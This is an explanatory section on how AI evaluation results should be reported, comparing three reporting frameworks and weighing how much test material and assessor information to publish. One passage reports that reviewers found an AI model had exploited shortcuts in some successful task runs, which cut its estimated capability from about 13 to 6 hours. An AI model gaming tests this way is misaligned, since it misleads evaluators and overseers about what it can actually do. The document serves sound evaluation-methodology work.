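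Tracing a score to its source can show that it means something different from what was claimed. For example, GPT-5's claimed score of 0.994 on the mathematics test MATH was its accuracy on the advanced part of one version, MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Different sources can also report very different scores for a model under the same test name. Reported scores for the model QwQ-32B on the test MMLU-Pro ranged from 12 to 76 percent.

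Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of results lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had tested the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders supplied 17 percent of the basic settings on average, and developers supplied none.

The checklist covers human judgment better than the cards do. It includes the recruitment of human judges, agreement between them, unresolved disputes over interpretation, and a way to correct errors after publication. In the data behind the cards, agreement is recorded in the same free-text field as other notes on how people labelled the benchmark. The data has no field for an adjudication log, even though the researchers' own codebook required them to log disagreements and resolve them without erasing them.

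The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* explains that a blank on a card means "not reported" and that no card certifies a model as safe. It also advises readers to cite the date of the data they used, which is good practice for any versioned report.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is mainly about AI agents that use tools over many steps. It recommends that reports describe the claim, the test's content, the system, the time and computing budget, the methods used to draw out the system's abilities, and the validity checks. These recommendations are all subject to "security or confidentiality concerns", which gives developers wide discretion to withhold details.

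OpenAI's recommendations don't include reporting human agreement or adjudication, although one of its examples shows why both matter. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. People then reviewed the successful runs and found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of them. Excluding those runs lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI recommends reporting which successes the reviewers disqualified and why, but not whether a second reviewer would have disqualified the same ones.

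NAAIMES is the most thorough of the three on technical records. It tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's answers and the automated judge's scoring, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact code version, and all relevant settings. It also tells them to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, but says only that they "may" consider measuring agreement between raters. Expert assessment is outside its scope, which probably explains why it has no rules for adjudication.

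| What a report should contain | Evaluation Cards checklist | OpenAI | NAAIMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim or purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System and settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Content or source of the items | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Background of human assessors | Yes | No | No |
| Agreement between human assessors | Yes | No | Optional |
| Adjudication log | No | No | No |
| Unresolved disputes | Over interpretation | No | No |
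| Record of changes | Yes | For the test setup | Yes |

An evaluating body could use the Evaluation Cards checklist as its outline, keep its technical records as NAAIMES recommends, and add the adjudication log. The log takes little work if the adjudicator writes down the reason for each decision when making it, but reconstructing 26 reasons afterwards would be slow and unreliable.

### How much to publish

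Publishing everything lets readers check a result most thoroughly, but it can harm people and make the test less reliable. Real conversations with a health chatbot may reveal that an identifiable person was suicidal or pregnant. Publication may also expose confidential material that the developer shared. Once test questions are public, developers can tune their systems to them, and the answers may end up in later models' training data. OpenAI therefore prefers private or newly written tasks where possible.

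Assessors have privacy interests too. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want studies on sensitive subjects to report more about annotators' backgrounds, but warn against collecting personal details that a study doesn't need. Readers need to know about the two nurses' licences and financial ties to judge how far to trust their scores, but they don't need the nurses' ages or home addresses, so the body has no reason to record those in the report.

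At the other extreme, the body could publish only a summary, which protects everyone and is quick to read, but readers have to take the result on trust. A summary of the example could truthfully state that two licensed nurses scored 200 answers and that 79 to 81 percent passed, yet omit the policy clause and all of the disputed wording. A hospital reading that summary couldn't tell whether it would have accepted "I'd feel much happier if you were in an emergency department right now."

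Restricted access is a compromise that lets approved researchers read the full record if they agree to keep it confidential. They can look for errors that a summary would hide, and the questions stay out of training data, but ordinary readers still depend on what those researchers report. The evaluating body or another independent organisation should decide who gets access, using published criteria, because a developer with a veto could keep its critics from seeing the record.

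Secrecy may also protect test questions less than evaluators expect. A developer that runs its chatbot on its own servers has already received every question. It may not know which conversations belonged to the evaluation, but if the evaluators publish even a few, the developer could use those to find the rest.

It is usually best for the body to publish the methods, the rubric, the counts and the adjudication log, and to keep some of the questions private for later rounds. It can release those questions once it stops using them. Goldfarb and colleagues replace about 35 percent of Forum AI's prompts between rounds, so the company could publish the retired prompts without revealing its current test.

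Everyone involved should know before the work begins which information will be made public. NATA's *General Accreditation Guidance* (2018), from Australia's laboratory accreditation body, notes that ISO/IEC 17025 now requires laboratories to tell customers what they will publish. An evaluating body should also tell its assessors, who may not want their names or the reasons for their judgments published.

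In the invented example, the evaluating body wrote the users' messages itself, so there are no real patients to protect. The verdict depends on the 30 disputed answers, so the body publishes all of them with the nurses' reasons, even though it then can't use those questions again. It keeps the other 170 private for comparison with the next round, publishes a hash of the complete file, and lets outside researchers apply to read the file. Those researchers should start with the 150 answers that both nurses passed, because any dangerous answer that both nurses missed would be among them.
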